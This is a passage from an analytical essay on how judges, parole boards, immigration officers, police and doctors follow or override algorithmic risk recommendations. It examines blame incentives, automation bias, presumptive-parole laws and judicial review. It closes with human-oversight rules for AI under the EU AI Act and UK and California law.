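Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame for a bad release with the legislature (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis). The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out others. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature, or because it saved them from having to give a reason. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people. A sharper test would compare Kentucky judges who were about to face an election with those who had just won one.

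Kentucky's judges still often resisted the recommendation. Their rate of release without money bail rose 15 points from 31%, so they still demanded money from, or detained, about half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it. That is close to the Colorado parole board's harsh override rate in 2023. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points. If the recommendation worked by giving judges cover against blame, that cover changed some decisions but did not lead judges to adopt the legislature's threshold.

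### Elections make judges heed warnings

Elections, which led Pennsylvania's trial judges to give longer sentences, also affect how bail judges use an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with colleagues who were not. Just before the election, those up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Shortly after the election, their release decisions returned to normal.

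Misconduct by defendants before trial hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't make judges use the algorithm more effectively. That seems right, but the lack of a clear change in misconduct is weak evidence that the extra detentions prevented nothing. The algorithm recommended detaining about 200 of every 1,000 defendants. If judges released 20 fewer of those 200 (ten percentage points), and 30% of those 20 would have committed misconduct, the number of defendants committing misconduct would fall by six per 1,000. A study with only 17 judges on the ballot could easily miss a drop that small.

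Their usual behaviour fits the hypothesis less well. Over the whole period, according to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues, judges released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained only 12% of those whom it recommended releasing. If voters punish release failures, elected judges would be expected to follow most warnings. Blame for unneeded detentions doesn't explain the leniency either, because an approaching election would then have made the judges more lenient. Something other than fear of voters must have kept them lenient for the rest of the term, perhaps their own view of when the law allows detention.

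A few signs suggest that ignoring a warning is worse for an official than never having had one. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after his office requested low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A score can therefore protect a judge who detains someone, even if it had little influence on her decision.

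### Immigration officers reject advice to release

Until June 2017, a risk assessment tool could recommend either detention or release to the US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers who decide whether to detain people facing deportation. ICE then stopped the tool from recommending release, and Hausman (2025) studied the effects in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the release recommendations and almost none of the detention recommendations. The hypothesis predicts this pattern when officers are blamed only for releases that go wrong.

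After the change, releases fell by about half, from 10% of decisions to 5%. So the release recommendations had apparently mattered even though officers usually rejected them. (The change also altered the tool's flight-risk scores, and Hausman couldn't separate the two effects.)

The officers' behaviour has other explanations besides fear of blame. They answer to supervisors, who became more likely to overrule the releases that officers still ordered. The officers may also have wanted to detain people. According to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), they began departing from the tool's advice in February 2017, just after President Trump's inauguration and four months before ICE changed the tool. *The Human Factor* also points to the agents' political preferences and enforcement priorities.

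ICE reduced disagreement between its officers and its risk assessment tool by changing the tool's recommendations, as Alabama's parole board later did. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year, but 7.6% after ICE adjusted the algorithm in 2014.

Hausman suggests that officers almost never overrode advice to detain because they lack judges' independence. Comparing override rates across settings gives this explanation some support.

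| Decision-makers | Harsh override rate | Lenient override rate |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost zero |
| Colorado parole board, regular hearings, 2023 | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| Virginia judges, deciding whether to divert people from prison | 57% | 27% |
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |

Supervised officers rank highest and elected judges lowest. But Utah's bail judges, who also have more independence than ICE officers, leaned even further towards harshness than Colorado's board. Thresholds and caseloads differ too much between these places for the order to prove anything.

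### Spanish police rarely raise a score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form and a system called VioGén assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit, reports that officers left the level unchanged in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 study, and the form has changed since. The rule against lowering the level remains in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol in force since June 2025.

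The software lets officers raise a score but not lower it, and lowering is the override that would most expose them to blame. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to accept it. The 95% acceptance rate therefore shows only that officers raised about 5% of scores, not that they would defer to scores they thought were too high.

That is surprisingly few if officers fear blame. Leaving a woman unprotected before an attack makes headlines, while hardly anyone would criticise an officer for protecting someone too much. Officers could have raised many scores, since 94% of active cases in 2015 were in the two lowest of the five risk levels. If the simplest version of the hypothesis were right, they would have resisted low scores as often as Colorado's parole board resists release recommendations.

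A low risk score might give overseers enough protection from blame to accept it. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) argues that an official who contradicts a system bears the blame alone if things go wrong, whereas people treat a mistake made by following the system as a fault in the protocol. The AI Incident Database carries a New York Times report about a woman whose husband killed her seven weeks after police accepted a low-risk score. The report focuses on the algorithm, which suggests that the system does take some of the blame.

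But cover from blame explains only why officers could accept low scores without much risk to their careers. Raising a score unnecessarily would waste some patrols, but that would threaten an officer's career much less than a killing would. Workload better explains why officers don't raise scores. Martínez Cristóbal attributes much of the deference to overwork and notes that officers must write an additional report if they disagree with the system. According to reframe Tech, the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, had only 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children in 2017, fewer than one per station. Eticas also cites a researcher who observed that officers relied on the system more when the pandemic added to their work, though it gives no figures.

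The 5% may also understate how often officers disagree with the score. Under the 2025 protocol, they can complete the form as many times as they need before sending the final version to the court. An officer who dislikes the result could change a doubtful answer instead of overriding the score, and would then be counted as accepting it.

American pretrial officers do something similar. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, mostly in Virginia. Officers there can override the tool's recommendation openly if they write a justification for the court. Many also said they influenced the score or how it reached the judge, sometimes without leaving any record. In one example that a count of overrides would miss, an officer said he counted informal work as employment, whether or not the defendant paid tax on it, because he thought the question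 was about how people spent their time.

The acceptance rate is even higher in Catalonia's prisons, which use a system called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as violence and reoffending. Staff consider the result when they decide on temporary leave or recommend parole. Telos, a magazine published by the Telefónica Foundation, cites a newspaper report that staff had contradicted the algorithm in 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009.

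Martínez Cristóbal describes a 2024 audit that found the full version of RisCanvi missed 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently. Staff who feared release failures would therefore have had good reason to raise many ratings. But they can also accept a low rating and still refuse parole for another reason. The 3.2% figure also doesn't show which way the changes went, so it is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

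### Insurance reviewers and radiologists

A health insurer may object more when its reviewers approve an unnecessary payment than when they wrongly deny a claim. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months. They used a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. An internal document predicted that only about 5% of patients would appeal, so few wrongful denials would come to light. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster.

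Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so those doctors were rubber-stamping the denials. The figure doesn't show whether they feared their employer or had too many claims to process. The incentive was more explicit at a UnitedHealth subsidiary. According to a 2023 investigation by the news site STAT, managers there told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and staff who didn't could face discipline. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and didn't decide coverage. If STAT's account is right, staff had a reason to accept the prediction whether they thought it too short or too long, because they could be disciplined for departing from it.

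When radiologists are sued, it is usually for missing a disease. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. The share rose to 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was 50%, which wasn't significantly different from the result without AI.

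Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly for contradicting a correct warning, but only a little more leniently for agreeing with a mistaken all-clear. If real juries react in the same way, radiologists have a reason to follow up whatever the AI flags, but much less reason to relax when it flags nothing. If people judge parole boards similarly, a recommendation to release would reduce the blame members face for a release that goes badly by less than a recommendation to deny would increase it. But the experiment measured only jurors' opinions, so it doesn't show how radiologists behave.

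Doctors also defer to AI when they face no legal risk. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. No patient could sue over these readings, so fear of a lawsuit can't explain the mistakes.

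### What people expect to answer for

Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to follow a machine without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simulated cockpit. Students with a computer aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to flag, while students who had only the instruments missed about 3%. Some students also followed the aid's instructions when the instruments showed it was wrong.

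Making people accountable can reduce both kinds of mistake. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors than students who weren't accountable. But the students could find the right answer by checking their instruments, while a parole board member can't look up whether someone will reoffend. Board members are also usually held accountable for only one kind of error, whereas these students were accountable for every kind.

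Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under certain conditions. People need to know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and they shouldn't know what answer their audience wants. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and ask how they reached the decision (process accountability) rather than only how things turned out (outcome accountability). If people can guess what the audience wants, they tend to give that answer. If they have already decided, they tend to look for justifications.

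An election meets few of these conditions. A bail judge can guess how voters will react if someone she released commits a violent crime, and few of them will ask how she weighed the evidence. If Lerner and Tetlock are right, she will move towards the decision voters want without getting better at judging risk, which is roughly what Angelova and colleagues found. A parole board is in much the same position after a notorious murder.

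Process accountability has its own weakness, because it depends on what the reviewer thinks a good process is. If a Spanish police officer's superiors only check that she has completed the form, accepting the score is her safest choice. If they ask which facts she compared with the score, including in cases where nothing went wrong, she has a reason to think about the score.

### Where incentives stop predicting

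Trust in algorithms, the most obvious rival explanation, can't easily account for lopsided overrides, because someone who distrusts an algorithm should doubt its advice to detain as well as its advice to release. The ICE officers rejected most of the tool's release recommendations and accepted nearly all its detention recommendations, so they weren't reacting to its general reliability. Workload can't easily explain the imbalance either, because a busy officer should accept advice in both directions unless one kind of override takes more time, as raising a score does in Spain.

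Skill and access to information explain some resistance better than fear of blame does. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County rejected faulty scores because they could check the original records. If they had only wanted to avoid blame, they would have had no reason to treat a wrongly low score differently from a correct low one.

The way a tool presents its advice also affects whether judges follow it. In their main bail study, Angelova and colleagues found that release rates drop sharply at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detain. Defendants on either side of that line are almost equally risky, so judges must be responding partly to the recommendation itself. They might fear contradicting it or find a clear instruction easier to use than a number.

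The biggest gap in the incentive account is probably that it leaves out personal differences between overseers. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that a judge's age, previous occupation and area all help predict whether she follows the tool. Half of the variation between judges was not explained by anything the researchers knew about them. Judges who departed from the advice often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Riley's pretrial officers also overrode recommendations, even though they did so far from public view, where fear of headlines should be weak. Some did so because the result went against their sense of what was right.

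Incentives therefore seem to predict how overseers change when their exposure to blame changes, but not how much they accept or resist to begin with. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the legislature backed leniency, and bail judges became stricter before an election, but neither change explains why one group started out harsh and the other lenient. For the same reason, Colorado's harsh override rate in 2023 is, by itself, weak evidence about fear of blame. The rise since 2020 is more useful evidence, provided that researchers can find out what changed for the board's members during that time.

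## Legal defaults and duties to give reasons

A legislature that thinks its parole board refuses too many low-risk people can make release the default, so that the board has to justify keeping an eligible person in prison. Or it can leave the board's discretion intact and require written reasons for each denial. Whether either method works depends mostly on details such as who qualifies, what counts as a reason and who can challenge a denial in court.

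### What a presumption changes

Under Hawaii's ordinary parole rule, the paroling authority can't grant parole unless there seems to be a reasonable probability that the prisoner will obey the law (Hawaii State Legislature, *Parole when*). For low-risk prisoners, the default is parole. The authority must release them on parole once they have completed the minimum sentence, unless one of five exceptions applies or there is "good cause" to refuse (Justia, *2023 Hawaii Revised Statutes*, 2023).

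The difference between the two rules matters most when the board is in doubt. Suppose 100 low-risk people apply for parole, and the board is sure that 60 should be released, sure that 20 should not, and undecided about the other 20. It denies 40 of them under the ordinary rule and 20 under the presumption of release. If the board is sure about everyone, it will decide every case the same way under both rules, unless the law also limits the grounds for refusal.

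The wording of a parole statute can also give prisoners a weak federal right. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a general constitutional right to parole, but that a statute saying the board "shall" release someone "unless" certain conditions exist can create an expectation of release that the Constitution protects. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), the Court said this protection amounts to a chance to be heard and a statement of the reasons for denial. Federal courts don't check whether the evidence supported the denial, so the strength of a presumption of release depends on the state's own means of enforcing it.

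### Four presumptions compared

| State | Who qualifies | Permitted grounds for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | People with a "high probability of parole" score, but not those serving life or whose main offence predates 12 December 2018 | A closed list of eleven |
| Hawaii | Low-risk people who have completed the minimum sentence | Five exceptions, or "good cause" |
| Colorado | Low- and very-low-risk people with a release recommendation and an approved parole plan | Any, but only by a majority vote of the full board |
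| New Jersey | People who reach their parole eligibility date | Failure to cooperate in rehabilitation, or a reasonable expectation of a parole violation |

(New Jersey uses a different standard for offences committed before August 1997.)

Michigan's list is the strictest. Before 2018, its board could deny a high-scoring applicant for any "substantial and compelling" reason. The ACLU of Michigan says members gave opinions without evidence, such as that a person "lacks empathy". The 2018 amendments to the Michigan Legislature's *Corrections Code of 1953* require objective reasons from a fixed list. Most are facts an outsider could check, such as major misconduct in prison, a pending felony charge or a refusal to take a required course. The list does not include the seriousness of the original crime or a lack of remorse. The board can cite substantial harm to a victim only if it has verified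 evidence that the judge could not have had at sentencing, which addresses much of the complaint that boards punish people twice for the same facts.

A determined board could still find ways around the list. It can deny parole to a prisoner whose plan doesn't adequately address his risks, which leaves room for judgment, but it must explain in detail what is wrong with the plan so that he can fix it. It can also rely on a psychological evaluation from the past three years that found a high risk. The state could weaken the scheme by raising the score that counts as a high probability, as Alabama did when it tightened its guidelines, but Michigan's corrections department would have to tell the legislature immediately.

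Hawaii's rule is much easier to avoid. The statute doesn't define "good cause" in the passage that creates the presumption. One of the five exceptions lets the authority refuse parole to a low-risk person whose extensive criminal record suggests future crime "in spite of" the risk assessment. Risk scores usually include criminal history already, so an authority that uses this exception is probably counting the record twice. The other four exceptions are narrower and cover recent misconduct equivalent to a crime, pending felony charges in the state, certain sexual and child-abuse offences, and the lack of an approved parole plan.

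Hawaii's parole authority also controls when the presumption starts, because it sets most minimum sentences. *Hawaii's Parole Board Is The Most Powerful In The Country* (Civil Beat, 2023) reports that it set minimums for 488 people in 2022. If a judge imposes a maximum of five years and the authority sets a minimum of four instead of two, a low-risk prisoner waits two more years before the presumption can help him. The authority can lower a minimum later, but in 2022 it granted only 31 of 162 requests to do so. The text published by the Hawaii State Legislature requires the state to check the risk tool's accuracy at least every five years, so the presumption should not rest indefinitely on an outdated score.

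### Why Colorado's extra votes did not prevent denials

Under Colorado's 2019 rule, one board member acting alone can't deny parole to a low-risk person who meets the conditions, and the board must send the corrections department a written basis for any denial. The rule doesn't limit the grounds for denial. Its current text appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1214* (2025), which proposed to repeal it.

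Suppose a full board has five members, and each independently has a 30% chance of wanting to deny a given applicant. A member deciding alone would deny him 30% of the time, but a majority would do so only 16% of the time. If each member's chance were 70%, a majority would deny him 84% of the time. Real members hear the same facts and influence one another, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. Still, a majority vote protects applicants from an unusually strict member much better than from a board that has become strict as a whole, as Colorado's had by 2023.

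The rule also covers fewer people than it seems to. The 47.5% harsh override rate comes from regular hearings, where one member usually decides, and most of those overrides concerned people at the two lowest risk levels. If members were following the law, most of these people must have fallen outside the rule. The rule excludes anyone who lacks an approved parole plan at the time of the hearing, or who has recently dropped out of a recommended programme, returned from a failed community placement, or received a warrant. It also uses the state's actuarial scale, whereas the matrix adjusts the scale's result for age and conduct, so a few people with a low matrix level would not have counted as low risk under the statute.

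The 2025 bill was meant to close some of these gaps. Its sponsors argued that an applicant should need an approved plan before release, not before the hearing. The version amended in committee would bar a member from denying parole because the plan was missing or inadequate, and would bar the board from denying it because an applicant had not finished treatment that he could take on parole. If an applicant had a warrant or a detainer (another agency's request to hold him), a public defender would first try to resolve it. The board would also have to report each month how many people met the criteria, what it decided and the general reasons for delay or deferral.

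The same version excluded people convicted of the most serious classes of felony and made the new presumption "subject to the final discretion of the parole board". It kept the majority vote for denials. The bill would therefore have removed several procedural grounds for refusing parole to low-risk people, but a strict majority could still have refused them because of the crime.

### What happened to release rates

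There is little evidence that these laws increased releases, mainly because states don't publish the figures. Wang found ten states with some form of presumptive parole and almost no data on how they use it. Vermont's board heard four presumptive cases in 2024 and approved all four, which is too few to show an effect.

A rough comparison using Wang's grant rates gives no sign that presumptive parole leads boards to grant parole more often. In the latest year with data, three of the ten states with presumptive parole (New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Vermont) granted at least half of all applications, as did almost the same proportion of the other states (seven of 25). The comparison can't show that presumptions have no effect, since some states are missing data and most presumptions cover only some applicants.

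Hawaii introduced its low-risk rule in 2012. Ten years later, Civil Beat reports, the authority granted 528 of 1,462 requests for parole, or 36%. Without a breakdown by risk level, it is unclear whether the authority released nearly all the low-risk applicants and few others, or often found good cause to refuse low-risk applicants.

Colorado has the best data over time. Its harsh override rate more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and 2023, although the 2019 law was in force throughout.

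Michigan may eventually provide a better test. Its corrections department must report each year how many high-probability applicants the board released and how many it denied on each of the eleven grounds. The list doesn't apply to older offences, so anyone convicted under the new law with a ten-year minimum sentence will not normally come before the board until at least the end of 2028. Early results will therefore mostly concern people with short sentences.

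### Reasons that satisfy the law without explaining the decision

Colorado requires parole board members to record a reason for each override, but almost nobody can enforce this requirement. The state's supreme court held in *In re Question Concerning State Judicial Review of Parole Denial* (1980) that courts may intervene only if the board fails to carry out a statutory duty. A member who records a reason has normally carried out that duty, even if the reason is weak.

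Stock phrases make the duty even easier to satisfy. Wang found that Montana's board repeatedly denied people parole because of the "nature and/or severity" of their offences and because parole would diminish the seriousness of the crime. These phrases could apply to anyone with the same conviction, so an applicant can't learn from them why the board refused him and not someone else. The board also cites strong objections from criminal justice agencies, a factor its statute doesn't list. Outsiders can at least see these reasons in Montana, but only four of the 35 states Wang studied publish any reasons for individual denials.

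New York law goes further, requiring the board to give reasons for a denial in detail and "not in conclusory terms". In 2011 the legislature also required the board's written procedures to incorporate "risk and needs principles" to measure rehabilitation and the likelihood of success after release. An appellate court enforced this change in *Garfield v. Evans* (2013), ordering a new hearing because the board had not used a COMPAS assessment.

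But commissioners can use a score without following it. In *Hamilton v. New York State Division of Parole* (2014), the same court upheld the board's decision to deny parole to a man with a strong prison record, because the law still let the board put most weight on his crime. The 2011 amendment had changed which factors commissioners must consider, but not how much weight they must give each one.

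Since 2017, commissioners have had to name any COMPAS scale they depart from and explain why. This rule is good for correcting errors, because a commissioner who thinks a man is more violent than his score indicates has to say so, and a reviewer can then look for evidence.

A commissioner who thinks the man has served too little time can avoid the rule, because she doesn't dispute any score. The board's own appeals unit has defended denials by saying that the panel accepted the assessment but found release incompatible with the welfare of society. The rule would therefore not apply to the many denials in Heller and colleagues' transcripts that cited only the crime.

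New York's courts are also reluctant to intervene. In *Silmon v. Travis* (2000), the state's highest court repeated that a judge may set aside a parole denial only for "irrationality bordering on impropriety". Some applicants meet that standard, as in *Rossakis v. New York State Board of Parole* (2016), where an appellate court found that the board had acted irrationally in denying parole to a woman who had killed a husband she described as abusive. The remedy was a new hearing, at which commissioners can deny parole again with better-written reasons.

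The COMPAS rule may have contributed to the rise in the board's release rate in 2018, but the rate had begun to climb earlier, after new commissioners joined. Legislators have repeatedly introduced a stronger measure, the Fair and Timely Parole bill, which would require release unless an applicant poses a current and unreasonable risk of breaking the law and supervision can't reduce that risk. Under the bill, commissioners could no longer accept a low score and still refuse parole for the crime alone.

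### Judicial review in England and Wales

The Parole Board for England and Wales already has a test of that kind, though a much stricter one. Cheema-Grubb (2026) explains in *Secretary of State for Justice v Glyn Razzell* that the Board may release a prisoner only if there is "no more than a minimal risk" of a further offence causing serious harm. The panel must consider the seriousness of the original crime as evidence about public protection, but it has no power to add punishment.

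Panels hear from psychologists and from prison and probation staff, who assess risk and often give a view on release. They don't receive a recommendation from a matrix like Colorado's. The Parole Board's *Decision Writing Guidance* (2025) tells panels to explain any disagreement with these professionals, whether it leads to release or refusal, and notes that courts expect fuller reasons when a panel rejects expert advice. The same edition removed the legal presumption in favour of release that panels had applied, until February 2025, to prisoners in the extended part of certain sentences.

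Prisoners can't appeal a refusal, but they can ask the High Court to decide whether it was lawful. According to the Solicitors Journal's *R (Halliday) v Parole Board*, judges currently ask whether the panel could reasonably have reached its conclusion on the evidence. They don't decide for themselves whether the prisoner is safe.

Ryan Halliday, who was serving life for firearms offences, won a new hearing because the panel's written reasons contained mistakes a judge could check. The panel wrongly said he had committed serious offences while on licence (supervised release). It relied on a prison disciplinary finding that he had overturned on appeal. It also discounted a psychologist's opinion partly because she had not seen some police intelligence, although the panel itself had given that intelligence no weight. One Pump Court's *High Court quashes unlawful no-release decision by the Parole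 Board* describes another 2026 case, in which a panel assumed that a life-sentenced prisoner's licence would end automatically after two years, which is legally impossible.

*R (Siratillah Ford) v Parole Board*, decided on 8 October 2026, went further. Ford had served part of a sentence for possessing a firearm and was living in the community when police arrested him on suspicion of kidnapping. The main link to the crime was a car registered to his siblings. A traffic camera had photographed a driver with darker skin than Ford's, and no evidence placed Ford in the area. The government recalled him to prison, and the panel refused to release him because it concluded that he had probably been involved in the kidnapping. It also inferred gang association partly from his music.

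The judge quashed the refusal as irrational. The Administrative Court Blog's *"Considerable Caution" in Approaching Unproven Allegations and Drill Music* (2026) calls this an unusual success and says it shows that several poorly supported steps can together make a decision irrational. That helps prisoners, because a panel's reasoning often has many small weaknesses but none serious enough to overturn the decision alone. But the blog also suggests that a future panel could lawfully reach the same result if it openly considered the facts in the prisoner's favour. The ruling also came almost 21 months after the refusal, a long wait for someone the panel may have had no good reason to keep in prison.

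These cases show why detailed reasons matter even when judges defer to a board. Halliday could prove the errors because the panel had listed the matters it gave particular weight. If it had written only that his risk remained too high, a judge would have had much less to examine.

### Who can challenge a release

Courts can also push a board towards refusal if the law makes releases easier to challenge than denials. In England and Wales, almost all the early challenges came from prisoners. In the 2018 ruling on John Worboys, published by the National Archives, the court said that nobody had challenged a release decision before. In 2026 the justice secretary sought ordinary judicial review of another release and lost. Landmark Chambers' *Zenshen v Parole Board* reports that the judge stressed the board's expertise and the high threshold for finding a decision irrational.

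The referral power in the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 avoids that threshold. Glyn Razzell's case was the first to reach a full hearing under that power. A court had convicted him of murdering his wife Linda in 2002. He denies the murder and has never said where her body is. After a two-day hearing and a review of a 1,187-page dossier, a panel that included a psychologist and a retired judge directed his release in April 2026. The justice secretary referred the decision to the High Court.

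Cheema-Grubb had to decide for herself whether Razzell's risk was minimal and quash the release if she was not satisfied that it was, even if she found nothing wrong with the panel's reasoning. She quashed it in August, according to Solicitor News' *High Court quashes Parole Board decision to release Glyn Razzell*. The result may well be right, since his supervision plan relied on his honesty and he had done no work on the causes of the offence. But a prisoner whom a panel refuses to release has no equivalent way to get a fresh decision from the High Court.

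Under government policy, the justice secretary can refer a case only if there is evidence that the panel may have misjudged the risk. Media coverage or notoriety is not supposed to be enough.

Michigan's law is similarly lopsided. Prosecutors and victims can appeal when the board grants parole, but in 1999 the state ended prisoners' right to appeal when the board denies it. The Michigan Supreme Court's *In Re Parole of Richard Allen McBrayer* (2023) shows the effect. McBrayer, who had admitted sexually abusing his stepdaughter, scored +11, and +3 was enough for a high probability of parole. The board granted him parole in 2011, 2015 and 2018, but each time the victim or the prosecutor appealed and the courts reversed the decision. Lower courts also reversed a fourth grant, but the state supreme court reinstated it because the lower courts had substituted their own view for the board's.

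The court added that the 2018 law doesn't change this deference. So although the closed list narrows the board's grounds for refusing a high-scoring applicant, an applicant refused on some other ground can't enforce the list through an ordinary appeal. The legislature, which can see the yearly totals, has to enforce it.

### A court that ordered release

A presumption of release can bind a parole board when a court is willing to enforce it, as happened in New Jersey. Sundiata Acoli was serving life for the murder of a state trooper in 1973 and had been eligible for parole since 1993. The law that applied to him required release unless the evidence showed a substantial likelihood that he would commit another crime. In *Acoli v. New Jersey State Parole Board* (2022), the state supreme court found that the board had not produced substantial evidence of such a likelihood. By three votes to two,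 the court ordered the release of Acoli, then 85, instead of sending him back for another hearing.

The statute made this possible because its test concerned only future crime, so the board could not defend its decision by pointing to the seriousness of the murder. It also put the burden of proof on the board, so thin evidence counted in Acoli's favour. In New York, he would instead have had to show that a refusal based on the killing of a police officer bordered on impropriety.

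A court can't supervise thousands of parole decisions by ordering one release, and Acoli's case took years. A lower court first ordered his release in 2014, but the supreme court reversed that order because the full board had not yet heard his case. Most applicants don't have the lawyers or the time for such a case. Wang cites experts who call New Jersey's parole system "fatally flawed", partly because the board fails to apply the presumption.

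### Louisiana forbids lenient overrides

Since August 2024, by contrast, Louisiana's parole committee has been able to release someone only if a validated instrument rates the person low risk. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) also requires three years without a major disciplinary offence before the eligibility date, along with courses and any necessary drug treatment. The committee can still refuse a low-risk applicant who meets every condition, and it can cancel a grant for any reason it considers appropriate until the person leaves prison.

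Under the old wording, still shown in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), a low-risk rating helped applicants by allowing two members of a three-member panel to grant parole if the other conditions were met. Now the rating is required, and all three members must agree. If each member independently has a 70% chance of favouring release, two or more will do so in 78% of cases, but all three in only 34%. The new voting rule could therefore cut grants by more than half even if every member judged applicants as before.

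The law lets committee members override the score as often as they like to refuse parole, but never to grant it, so they cannot act on private information that someone is safer than his score suggests. Verite News and ProPublica reported in 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who lost his chance of parole because the state's instrument rated him a moderate risk. The instrument relies on facts such as age at first arrest, which good conduct cannot change.

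The case for Louisiana's rule is that it prevents a persuasive applicant from talking a panel into a bad release, and that overrides of risk scores have often made forecasts worse. But that argument would also justify limits on overrides that deny parole, and the law has none. The rule also stops the committee from learning through its own releases whether the instrument overestimates the risk of people rated moderate.

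The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) ended parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024, so the rule now matters mainly for people in prison for older crimes.

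## How far the parole case carries over to AI systems

Louisiana's law specifies which way its parole committee may depart from a risk score. Laws on human oversight of AI seldom include a similar rule. They require someone who can overrule the system but give little guidance on which errors that person should catch.

### What the law asks of overseers

The best-known human oversight duty is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and the courts. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

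These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. A European parole score would probably fall under the earlier date.

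Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers can also distrust a system too much. They suggest that the EU may regard wrongly rejecting a system's output as less serious than wrongly following it. If so, a company that builds AI systems has a reason to make them display warnings that their output may be wrong, so that users lean towards rejecting it. The resulting mistakes would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about.

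The Act warns against following the machine too readily. Parole shows that this warning is incomplete, because a board can wrongly keep someone in prison or wrongly release them whether it follows the recommendation or rejects it. Colorado's board can understand its instrument, disagree with it and overrule it, so it could satisfy most of Article 14 while rejecting half of all recommendations to release.

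Article 14 does single out one error, a false match by a system that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage. It requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but requires no such check when the system fails to find a match. National or EU law can waive the two-person check for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes may deprive someone of their liberty.

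Rules in force since 5 February 2026 replaced Britain's general ban on automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The safeguards apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that a reviewer should be trained, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer must do this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. But a loan officer who carefully reviewed every case, confirmed all the system's refusals and overturned half its approvals would meet all these criteria. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently.

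California's privacy regulations define human involvement in a similar way. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business that meets this standard avoids the rules on automated decisions, as the National Law Review explains. In both places, adding a human reviewer can therefore remove other protections. This is safe only if the reviewer does at least as much good as those protections would have.

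### Green's case against oversight requirements

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that reviewers usually don't provide the oversight that policies call for. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

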